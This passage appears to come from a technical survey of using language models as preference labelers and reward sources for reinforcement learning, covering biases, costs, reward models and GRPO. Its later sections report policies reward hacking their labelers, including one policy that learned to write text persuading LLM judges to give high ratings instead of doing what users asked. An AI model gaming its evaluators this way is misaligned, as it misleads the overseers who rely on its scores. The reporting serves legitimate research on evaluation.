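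The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If people agree with each other on 75% of pairs overall, a labeler can reach 85% when every pair splits about 85 to 15, but no labeler can exceed 75% on average when half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split. The ceiling for the full summarization dataset lies somewhere in this range. It is higher for the confident pairs, so 78.0% may leave more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

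Measuring agreement against a majority vote raises the ceiling further. If 85% of people prefer one response, the majority of three people picks it 94% of the time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that labelers agreed with the human majority more often than pairs of annotators agreed with each other, but cautions against comparing the two rates directly.

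The best reference is a second person who judges the same pairs. In the student comparisons, two raters agreed on only 55% of the pairs where GPT-6 Luna was least confident and 82% of those where it was most confident. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from 2024. But people had rated the better responses 0.97 out of 1 on average and the worse ones 0.12, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would label two similar summaries.

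### Labeler size and newer labelers

Among the PaLM 2 labelers of 2023, agreement on summarization rose with model size, from 62.7% for the smallest to 78.0% for the largest. Newer labelers still show a large gap on pairs with clear winners. *SESSE* (2026) tested three labelers on 1,000 RewardBench pairs. Combining its results for different groups of pairs gives about 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69% for Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

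Progress is harder to see in agreement with ordinary preference data. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on four small samples:

| Dataset | Pairs | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 40 | 75% | 75% |
| Stack Exchange answers | 40 | 65% | 65% |
| Truthfulness | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Math | 20 | 50% | 70% |

PaLM 2 Large had reached 69.1% on helpful dialogue in 2023. The 6-point difference is smaller than the standard error of 7 points for 40 pairs. Inconsistent human labels could be limiting the scores of both generations of labeler, but the sample is too small to tell. The project rejected GPT-5.5 as its main labeler because of its math result, although the difference between 10 and 14 right answers out of 20 could easily be chance.

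An agreement rate can also hide how often a judge gives both responses the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked responses correctly at similar rates, 76.5% and 77.7%. These figures must exclude ties, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave equal scores to 59.7% of pairs and GPT-5.2 to 24.8%. Across all pairs, GPT-5.2 identified the better response about 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 31%. Developers who use ratings should report the tie rate alongside the agreement rate.

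### Categories in which the labeler is weak

An average over all prompts can hide a category in which the labels are no better than guesses. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found this when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label responses to Chinese and English prompts. The labeler reasoned before scoring each pair, and the team averaged its scores over both orders. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The last column shows accuracy after the team changed the procedure for two of them:

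| Category | Basic labeling | Hybrid labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Math | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Other tasks, such as summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

The labeler tended to reward detail and attractive style even when the answer was wrong. The hybrid procedure therefore checks correctness first:

1. The labeler extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with a known correct answer.
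2. Every response with the right answer beats every response with a wrong one. Two wrong responses count as a tie, and the pair adds nothing to the reward model's loss.
3. The labeler compares the reasoning of responses that reached the right answer.

This only raised the labeling cost from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 for a prompt with nine responses, but it requires a known answer for each prompt. The team also used GPT-4 to find harmful responses from the policy, and had the policy rewrite them to create pairs for harmlessness training.

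Li and colleagues trained one policy on each set of labels. Human reviewers recorded how often they preferred each policy's response to the starting model's, with ties counting half, and how often a response was satisfactory on its own:

| Model | Wins over the starting model | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.9% |
| Basic labels | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Hybrid labels | 56.9% | 65.0% |

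Reviewers preferred the policy trained on basic labels to the starting model, but they found fewer of its responses satisfactory, a decline that a preference test alone would not have shown. The policy had learned to write in more detail, which improved answers that were already good but added errors to others.

The test had only 240 prompts, so the drop amounts to 11 responses and the hybrid policy's gain to 5. Standard benchmarks provide stronger evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four of them had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic labels and stayed at 47.3 with hybrid ones. But the gap between the two policies' best checkpoints was less than a point, and both policies got worse with further training, so better labels seem mainly to have delayed the damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old labeler, and newer ones are much better at math, but checking answers against a key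 is still safer than asking a model for a preference.

### A preference for longer responses

Averaging over both answer orders does not remove a labeler's preference for longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to the same creative prompt. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

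Longer answers may simply have been better, and people often prefer them too. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with human choices on Anthropic's dialogue data and defined the bias as:

length bias = error rate when people chose the shorter response − error rate when people chose the longer one

GPT-4 disagreed with people 32.8 percentage points more often when they had chosen the shorter response than when they had chosen the longer one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 percentage points.

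This measure can exaggerate the bias. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the longer response, and the labeler chooses it 70% of the time. The labeler disagrees with 70% of the human choices for the shorter response and 30% of those for the longer one. Its measured length bias would be 0.40, although it favors length as much as people do. A second set of human choices on the same pairs would show how much of the measured bias comes from ordinary disagreement. A simpler check is to compare how often the labeler and the people choose the longer response.

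The measure also treats a difference of one word the same as a difference of 200, so Saito and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length. In the example pair, A has 23 words and B has 17. The labeler favors A, but we can't tell from this one verdict whether it was responding to the missing partner and deadline or to the extra words.

Another check uses only pairs in which the two answers are similar in length. *AISE-Bench* (2026) built 173 such pairs from answers to academic questions. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 and two open-weight labelers scored about 0.73, so these labelers were using more than length.

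The bias persists in newer labelers. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a version of Claude Sonnet that supplied rewards during reinforcement learning favored longer responses, and more of the trained policy's answers reached the maximum length. But the direction of the bias can differ by task. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it rated them one at a time.

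### A preference for the labeler's own style

Labelers can also favor text from their own model family. Saito and colleagues argue that this bias matters less for preference labels than for leaderboards, because the two responses usually come from the same policy. It becomes relevant when a dataset mixes responses from several models. Li and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some responses written by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

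Recent evidence on whether models favor responses from their own family is mixed. In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5 to strong models from other companies in 76% to 83% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own responses to those of three rivals, including GPT-5.1, in more than 74%. Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude models too low. A high win rate can reflect real quality, but the judges favored different models, which suggests that quality is not the whole explanation.

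*Legal Research Bench* (2026) found no leniency toward a labeler's own family among GPT, Gemini and Claude labelers, because each agreed with human experts least often when judging models from its own provider. But a lenient labeler could produce the same result, since low agreement doesn't show which direction the errors go. A clearer test would use pairs with one response from the labeler's family and check whether the labeler's mistakes favor that response more often than the other.

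### Whether better agreement produces a better policy

Lee and colleagues tested this by training two summarization policies, one on labels from the short prompt without a rationale, which had 76.1% agreement, and the other on labels from the detailed prompt with a rationale, which had 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or an estimated 55% if the summaries had been equal in length.

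The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the better labels correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, and the one trained on the worse labels predicted 77.9%. If better labels improved the policy by making the reward model more accurate, the first reward model should have been the more accurate one.

The 59% is statistically significant, so evaluators did prefer one of these two policies, but it does not show that agreement was the cause. Reinforcement learning gives somewhat different results each time, and with one run per prompt, the policy with the better labels would come out ahead half the time by chance. The prompts also differed in how extreme their soft labels were, because a rationale makes them more extreme. Isolating the effect of agreement would take several runs at each of several levels of agreement.

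Another comparison in the same study suggests that a labeler's agreement with people is only weakly linked to how well the trained policy performs. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people far less often than PaLM 2 Large, but the policies trained on their labels did not differ significantly in how often they beat the baseline. Averaging over both response orders had probably turned much of the small labeler's position bias into labels near 0.5, which do less harm than confident mistakes.

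Newer studies also find that a more accurate labeler can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained labelers for creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote a rationale before answering, and others answered directly. On a fixed set of story pairs, the labelers that wrote rationales were more accurate at every size. Each labeler then judged new pairs that a policy generated during its DPO training. In seven of eight matched settings, the labelers that answered directly produced the better policy.

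With 4-billion-parameter labelers, the policy trained with direct verdicts peaked at an Elo rating of 961, and the one trained with rationales peaked at 803. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the first policy would win about 71% of comparisons with the second. By step 460, the rationale policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose labeler had received no training for the task. Yet the rationale labeler was right on 83.2% of the fixed pairs, and the untrained labeler on 60.0%. High accuracy on the fixed pairs evidently did not guarantee that a labeler could reliably judge the responses that the policy learned to write.

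Large differences in accuracy still mattered, because trained labelers led to higher peaks than untrained ones with both formats. The result also depends on a 32-billion-parameter model used in place of human judges. That model answered directly and had the same kind of training as the direct labelers, so it may share some of their preferences. A smaller test with a different judge was inconclusive.

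Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, offer one explanation for such reversals. They had labelers check responses against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or scoring it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the labeler, scores were less accurate than true-or-false answers in all four settings, but the policy trained on scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Scores produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups of responses. Most of the gains were small, the policies had under 2 billion parameters, and other models supplied the answers counted as correct.

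Better labels sometimes help a great deal. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), correcting the answers used as rewards raised a model's accuracy after training from 38.4% to 51.9%. Those labels were answers to clinical problems, so an error rewarded a false answer, and the test had only 50 cases. For preference labels, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that removing an extra 4.4 percentage points of label errors made no measurable difference to how accurately a small DPO policy ranked responses. When the team deliberately corrupted 20% or more of the labels, the policy separated good and bad responses by clearly smaller margins.

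The kind of error seems to matter as much as the number of errors, because a consistent bias does not average out as random mistakes do. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that labelers with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they wrongly accept or reject a citation. *Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro because of this kind of bias. Gemini agreed slightly more with experts, but it wrongly rejected answers about three times as often as it wrongly accepted them.

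Agreement is therefore most useful for ruling labels out. Agreement near 50% in a category, or a sharp drop on pairs where people prefer the shorter response, is a good reason to stop and change the procedure. When two procedures differ by only a point or two, it is better to choose the one whose labels produce the policy people prefer in small training runs.

### The cost of a label

Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.06 per label uses GPT-4's prices in 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. With an 830-token prompt and a 61-token rationale for each of the two orders, the sum is:

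2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The $0.67 for a human label comes from Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for the post and both summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labeler.

At these prices, labeling all 92,000 pairs in the summarization dataset would cost about $5,500 with the language model and $62,000 with people. Having people label 500 test pairs would add $335, or about 6%, to the cost of using the model.

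Token prices and output lengths have changed since 2023. If a reasoning model wrote 2,000 tokens per order instead of 61, the same formula would give $0.29 per label. A current estimate needs the labeler's prices and a count of all its output tokens, including any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for.

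## Training a reward model or querying the labeler directly

A developer can turn the labeler's judgments into rewards in two ways. One is to train a reward model on a fixed set of labels and use its scores during reinforcement learning. The other is direct querying, in which the labeler rates each new response the policy generates during training.

### The two routes step by step

On summarization, Lee and colleagues ran the reward-model route like this:

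1. The labeler judges 92,000 pairs of summaries in both orders.
2. The developers train a reward model on the soft labels until its accuracy levels off, which takes two or three passes through the data.
3. The policy summarizes a post, and the reward model scores the summary.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares this score with the score it expected for the post. It makes the summary more likely if the score is higher and less likely if it is lower, subject to the KL penalty.

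The third and fourth steps repeat throughout training and do not use the labeler. Training the reward model is a form of distillation, because one model learns to reproduce another's judgments.

Direct querying needs no pairs and no reward model:

1. The policy summarizes a post.
2. The labeler receives the post, the summary and an instruction to rate the summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The prompt ends with "SCORE:".
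3. Software computes the expected score and rescales it to between −1 and 1. The result is the reward.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy as before.

A linear rescaling is:

reward = 2 × (expected score − 1) / 9 − 1

In the earlier pointwise example, response A had an expected score of 7.1 and response B had 6.7. Their rewards are 0.36 and 0.27.

The two scores differ by 0.09, whereas a reward model trained on the soft label of 0.574 would score A 0.30 points higher than B. The size of the gap matters because training balances the reward against a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues weight the reward at 0.95 and the penalty at 0.05. If A and B start out equally likely, the ideal policy under these weights would make A about 5 times as likely as B with a gap of 0.09, and about 300 times as likely with a gap of 0.30. A developer who switches from one route to the other should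 therefore retune the KL penalty.

### Staleness

A reward model learns from responses that existed before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its responses look less and less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

Suppose the reward model has learned from pairs like A and B that a summary should mention the partner and the deadline. The policy then learns to include more facts, and after a few thousand updates it also lists the city, the salary and the man's age. If no summary in the training pairs had this many facts, the reward model has had no examples of when extra facts make a summary worse, and it may keep raising the score for each one.

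Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested a reward model on unfamiliar data. The model also estimated its uncertainty about each pair, based on how far the pair was from the training data. Uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks than on its training dataset, and the model ranked uncertain pairs wrongly more often. Strong labelers can be more accurate on such pairs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9% of the hard RM-Bench pairs that the Skywork reward model got wrong.

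The mismatch existed from the start of Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment. The 92,000 pairs came from a dataset that OpenAI released in 2020, so PaLM 2 had not written any of the summaries.

Direct querying avoids this problem because the labeler is not trained on an early policy's responses. But the labeler can still misjudge a new kind of response, and a policy can learn to exploit these mistakes.

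### A direct comparison on summarization

Lee and colleagues tested both routes with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler. This is the same size of model as the policy, and they chose it to save computation. Human evaluators compared the resulting summaries:

| Comparison | Win rate | Estimated win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct querying against the supervised baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Reward model against the supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |
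| Direct querying against the reward model | 60% | 56% |

Without the length correction, the advantage of direct querying is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues do not report a significance test for the corrected figures.

On helpful dialogue, the policy trained by querying the labeler directly beat the baseline 66% of the time. The labeler and the starting policy were the same model with the same parameters, so the model improved by learning from its own ratings.

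Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on summarization. Direct querying avoids staleness, and it uses the labeler's judgments without first distilling them into another model. But the two rewards differed in other ways too:

- **Pairwise and pointwise judgments.** The reward model learned from comparisons, while direct querying used ratings of single summaries. A prompt with one summary gives no scope for PaLM 2 Extra-Small's strong bias toward the second position.
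- **Rationales.** The labeler wrote a rationale before each comparison but not before each rating.
- **Instructions.** The comparison prompt used the detailed preamble, while the rating prompt asked only about quality.

Pointwise ratings alone could explain much of the gain, especially since Wang and colleagues later found that small labelers do well when they rate single responses without a rationale. A developer could isolate the effect of distillation by having the labeler rate every summary in the fixed dataset, training a reward model to predict those ratings, and comparing that model with the labeler queried directly using the same rating prompt.

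### When the reward model judges better than its labeler

Distillation can lose some of the labeler's knowledge, but it can also remove some of its errors. The table compares how often the labelers and the reward models in Lee and colleagues' study picked the response that people preferred:

| Task and labeler | Labeler | Reward model trained on its labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
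|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 79.3% |
| Summarization, PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The reward model trained on the small labeler's verdicts was more accurate than the labeler itself. Their accuracies were measured on different test sets, but this probably does not explain the gain. The labeler's summarization test contained only clear pairs, and Lee and colleagues mention no such filter for the reward model's test. If there was none, the reward model did better on harder pairs.

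The likely reason is that a reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot learn to prefer whichever response comes second. Averaging over both orders had also weakened the labels where the labeler's choice changed with the order. The reward model also started from a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small already trained to summarize forum posts, while the labeler was a general model.

With PaLM 2 Large as the labeler, the reward models were less accurate than the labeler on all three tasks. The filter used for summarization makes the gap on that task look larger than it is. On the two dialogue tasks, which had no such filter, the reward models were 1.3 and 2.4 points less accurate than the labeler.

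Combining human and AI labels, as in Constitutional AI, does not always help. When Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on both, the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judging generated websites, states that a reward model trained on enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run than a general-purpose labeler. It adds that many developers lack the data and computing power to train one.

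### Labeler calls and latency

The number of labeler calls depends on the size of the dataset in one route and on the length of the training run in the other. For Lee and colleagues' summarization task, the counts are roughly:

- **Reward model:** 92,000 pairs × 2 orders = 184,000 calls.
- **Direct querying:** 117,000 posts × 8 passes = about 935,000 calls.

Direct querying therefore uses about five times as many calls. The gap is smaller if the labeler writes a rationale before each comparison, because the two-step procedure then takes 368,000 calls.

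The earlier estimate of $5,500 for labeling the pairs used 2023 GPT-4 prices. At those prices, a rating with a 500-token prompt would cost $0.015, and the whole run would cost about $14,000.

This comparison assumes the same labeler is used whether it labels pairs for a reward model or scores responses directly. With a labeler as small as PaLM 2 Extra-Small, producing a single score takes about as much computation as running a reward model of the same size. Direct querying then adds almost no extra computation to reinforcement learning, and it avoids labeling pairs and training a reward model. With a much larger labeler, using a reward model usually takes less computation, because the large model judges each pair once and a small model scores the responses during reinforcement learning.

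The number of training runs also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used direct querying to train a 3-billion-parameter policy under 41 different conditions. The labeler, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. Each run had 1,000 steps with 128 responses per step, so it needed 128,000 ratings, fewer than Lee and colleagues needed for their reward model. All 41 runs together needed about 5.2 million. A reward model can serve many runs without further labeling, but only if they all use the same criteria, and in this study the rubric changed with the condition, so one reward model would not have been enough.

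Labeling speed is also a constraint, because direct querying makes every update wait for the labeler to finish. With a reward model, a slow labeler delays only the start of training. Xu and colleagues consider the delay from direct querying prohibitive for labelers that write long rationales, even with ample hardware.

Sending requests to the labeler in parallel shortens the wait for ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* allowed up to 100 requests at once, and up to three attempts per rating in case the labeler failed to return a valid one.

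Querying the strongest labelers directly throughout training may be impractical. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert labeler. Opus could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning for each rating. The paper used training directly on these ratings as an upper limit for comparison, but considers it impractical for ordinary training. In the paper's own method, Haiku also supplies the rewards, guided by written feedback from Opus on a smaller number of responses.

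A hosted labeler could also change while it is in use, a risk that Lee and colleagues note for the PaLM 2 models available through Google's cloud service. If the provider updates the labeler partway through direct querying, the reward changes too, but a finished set of labels is not affected.

### Relabeling in rounds and online feedback

A developer can reduce staleness and still use a reward model by relabeling in rounds. After some reinforcement learning, the current policy generates new pairs, the labeler judges them, and the developer trains a new reward model. Lee and colleagues describe this process as time-consuming, but it need not take more labeler calls. Four rounds of 23,000 pairs take the same number of calls as one round of 92,000.

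Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this idea to its limit by labeling new pairs at every training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The labeler chooses the better one.
3. The developer updates the policy on this pair with the DPO loss or a similar one.

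The pairs always come from the current policy, and no reward model is needed, but the labeler returns only hard labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes the method for this and for using losses designed for fixed datasets. It instead trains the policy on numerical ratings from the labeler, and reports better results than online DPO.

New pairs do not help if the judge cannot assess them. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues trained small policies with online DPO and deliberately included a weak judge, a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small pre-chatbot language model. On harmlessness, this judge often preferred the trained policies to the models they started from more than 90% of the time, yet some of these policies lost more than 10 percentage points in average accuracy across seven standard benchmarks. With a stronger reward model, Skywork, the win rates were only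 50–60%, but the policies kept more of their abilities.

The team also tested whether choosing which pairs to label makes better use of the labeler. Their method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied rewards. It gave no consistent improvement over random selection and took about 20 times as long per update. It clearly helped only with Gemma-2B, the least stable policy. With the DeBERTa judge, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection, because some runs collapsed, compared with 0.4 points under the team's method.

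### Comparing responses within a group

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, often eight. It measures each response against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This can easily happen when the labeler writes a whole-number rating from 1 to 5.

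Pairwise judgments avoid many of these ties. The labeler compares every response with every other, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If response A beats five of the seven other summaries of the post, its reward is 5/7, or 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. The developer has to measure progress separately, for example by comparing the policy's responses with a fixed set from another model.

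A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, and a group of 16 has 120. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. To avoid this growth, *IRPM* (2026) trains a labeler on preference pairs to rate one response at a time, so a group of eight needs only eight ratings.

A knockout tournament also reduces the number of comparisons. With eight responses it takes seven matches to find a winner, so three tournaments with different random draws take 21. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compared this with the other methods on long-form writing:

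| Source of the reward | Labeler calls per prompt | Training time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single responses | 8 or more | – | 39.0 |
| Comparison of every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |

The paper argues that a labeler has difficulty rating responses consistently when it cannot see the others. That would explain why ratings did worst, but not why tournaments beat the full set of comparisons, which contains more information. The way each method turns wins into rewards may matter, or some of the difference may be chance.

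Single ratings remain the usual baseline. *RankBuffer* (2026), for example, has the labeler write three to five criteria for each prompt and then score every response against them from 0 to 10. The score becomes a reward between −1 and 1, much as in Lee and colleagues' method.

### Rubrics and a fixed opponent

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison method that requires fewer calls to the labeler. The labeler compares each new response with one anchor response to the same prompt, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to the size of the group. It uses a rubric with nine attributes and chooses one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. Software then converts the level to a reward between 0 and 1.

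This method also offsets position bias without a second call. For each prompt, the policy's responses all appear in the same position relative to the anchor. If the labeler favors that position, it raises the whole group's rewards by a similar amount, and GRPO removes the increase when it subtracts the group average. The correction is not exact because a response already at the top level cannot go higher.

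The Beam team tried two other kinds of reward. Ratings of single responses used only about a quarter of the available range within a group, which left little difference between the scores of good and mediocre responses. Rewards computed from the verdict tokens were close to the maximum even when the two responses were about equally good. Temperature scaling is meant to correct this overconfidence, which rewards the policy for trivial differences during reinforcement learning.

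The labeler also favored long responses, so the team subtracted a penalty that grew with response length. The first version of the training recipe still peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the labeler. The second stopped improving early, and only the final version improved throughout training.

### Sending only uncertain pairs to the labeler

Xu and colleagues combine a fast reward model with a slow but stronger labeler. Their reward model compares two responses and estimates the difference between their rewards. This is enough for reinforcement learning, because a response's advantage over the rest of a group of K responses is an average of differences:

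advantage of response i = sum of (rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other responses j / (K − 1)

For each pair, the reward model estimates the difference in reward and its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system uses the estimate. Otherwise, the labeler judges the pair and returns a winner or a tie.

The uncertainty here measures how unfamiliar the pair is, not how close the two responses are in quality. The reward model can label a pair like A and B, with a preference probability of 0.574, if the pair resembles its training data, because a stronger labeler cannot settle a difference in taste. The labeler would judge a pair in a style that the policy has only just learned, because the reward model's staleness causes the most errors on such pairs.

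With the same number of labeler calls, choosing pairs by uncertainty produced more accurate judgments and better policies than choosing them at random.

### Reasoning labelers as a source of rewards

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning labelers in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026).

They treated the ratings of one strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the correct ones. This gold-standard labeler had two jobs. It rated the responses from which smaller labelers learned, and it later evaluated the policies that trained on those labelers' ratings. All ratings used a scale from 0 to 9. The experiment had three stages:

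1. The gold-standard labeler rated responses from a public preference dataset, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these ratings. Non-reasoning labelers learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning labelers first learned to imitate the gold-standard labeler's reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the correct ones.
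3. Each labeler supplied rewards for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the expected score. The policies trained with GRPO on about 117,000 prompts that the labelers had not seen, for up to 1,200 steps.

The second stage for reasoning labelers mainly taught them to follow the answer format. The share of malformed outputs, such as text that never ended, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

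The method falls between training a reward model and querying the labeler directly. Its labelers rate each response directly, but like a reward model, they are distilled from a stronger model on a fixed dataset.

Training with a reasoning labeler took much more compute. The team used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the labeler, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. With at least 1,024 responses per step, the labeler produced at least 1.2 million ratings. The 8-billion-parameter labeler averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per rating on the test set. At that rate, the training ratings would require more than a billion tokens.

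The next table shows how closely the labelers matched the gold-standard ratings, and how the gold-standard labeler rated the policies that trained on them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Labeler | Agreement | Gold-standard ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
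| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

Agreement did not predict which labelers would produce highly rated policies. The 14-billion-parameter labeler with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies failed. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning labeler had lower agreement than either 14-billion-parameter labeler, but its policies kept improving by the gold standard.

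Training with the non-reasoning labelers led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the labeler that trained them, while their gold-standard ratings dropped. With larger labelers, the gold-standard ratings peaked higher and dropped later, but they still dropped. Neither a KL penalty, tried at four strengths, nor the rubrics that the gold-standard labeler wrote for each prompt prevented the drop.

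The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team trained 8-billion-parameter labelers on shorter reasoning from the gold-standard model. A labeler that averaged 43 tokens had an agreement of 79.9, and its policies showed more severe reward hacking than those of a labeler that averaged 200 tokens. Both labelers did worse than the one that averaged 982 tokens. The labeler's size mattered too, as policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning labeler also got worse in the end.

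### Why the best-rated policies were not the best

Liu and colleagues read the responses of the most successful Llama policy and found that it had learned to write text that persuades a language model to give a high rating, instead of doing what users asked. All of the more than 100 responses they checked used this strategy. This finding weakens the experiment's apparent support for reasoning labelers.

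The team had expected some exploitation because they had seen it in early tests. The labeling prompt already included an instruction to give such responses a very low score. The team then strengthened the prompt in several ways, including by adding warnings about this specific strategy, but the gold-standard labeler still did not recognize it.

The strategy also worked on a labeler that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two responses, the policy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%.

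Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on pairwise verdicts, using the share of comparisons won as the reward. This took about six times as long as training on pointwise ratings on the same hardware. The fine-tuned labelers chose the same winner as the gold standard on 94.8% of test pairs with reasoning and 90.0% without. The policy trained with the reasoning labeler again exploited it, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

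Both kinds of labeler therefore led to reward hacking. With a non-reasoning labeler, the policy exploited weaknesses that the gold-standard labeler did not share, so the gold-standard ratings exposed them. With a reasoning labeler, it exploited weaknesses that the two labelers shared. Policies trained with reasoning labelers that had not imitated the gold standard's reasoning failed the gold-standard evaluation, which supports this explanation. The higher ratings seem to reflect the labeler's similarity to the evaluator rather than better judgment.

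The same problem affects the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, which favored labelers that answered directly. In each study, the labelers that worked the same way as the evaluator did better. Neither study used human judges to compare the policies, so whether reasoning labelers produce better policies remains open.

Liu and colleagues recommend training labelers on responses that have fooled them, updating prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several labelers. The Arena-Hard result shows that a second language model is not a sufficient check, even if it comes from another developer's model family and judges in a different format. People need to confirm a rising reward by reading a sample of the policy's responses at regular points in training. Benchmarks with checkable answers also help because they can reveal a loss of ability like the one Oh and colleagues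 found despite win rates above 90%.
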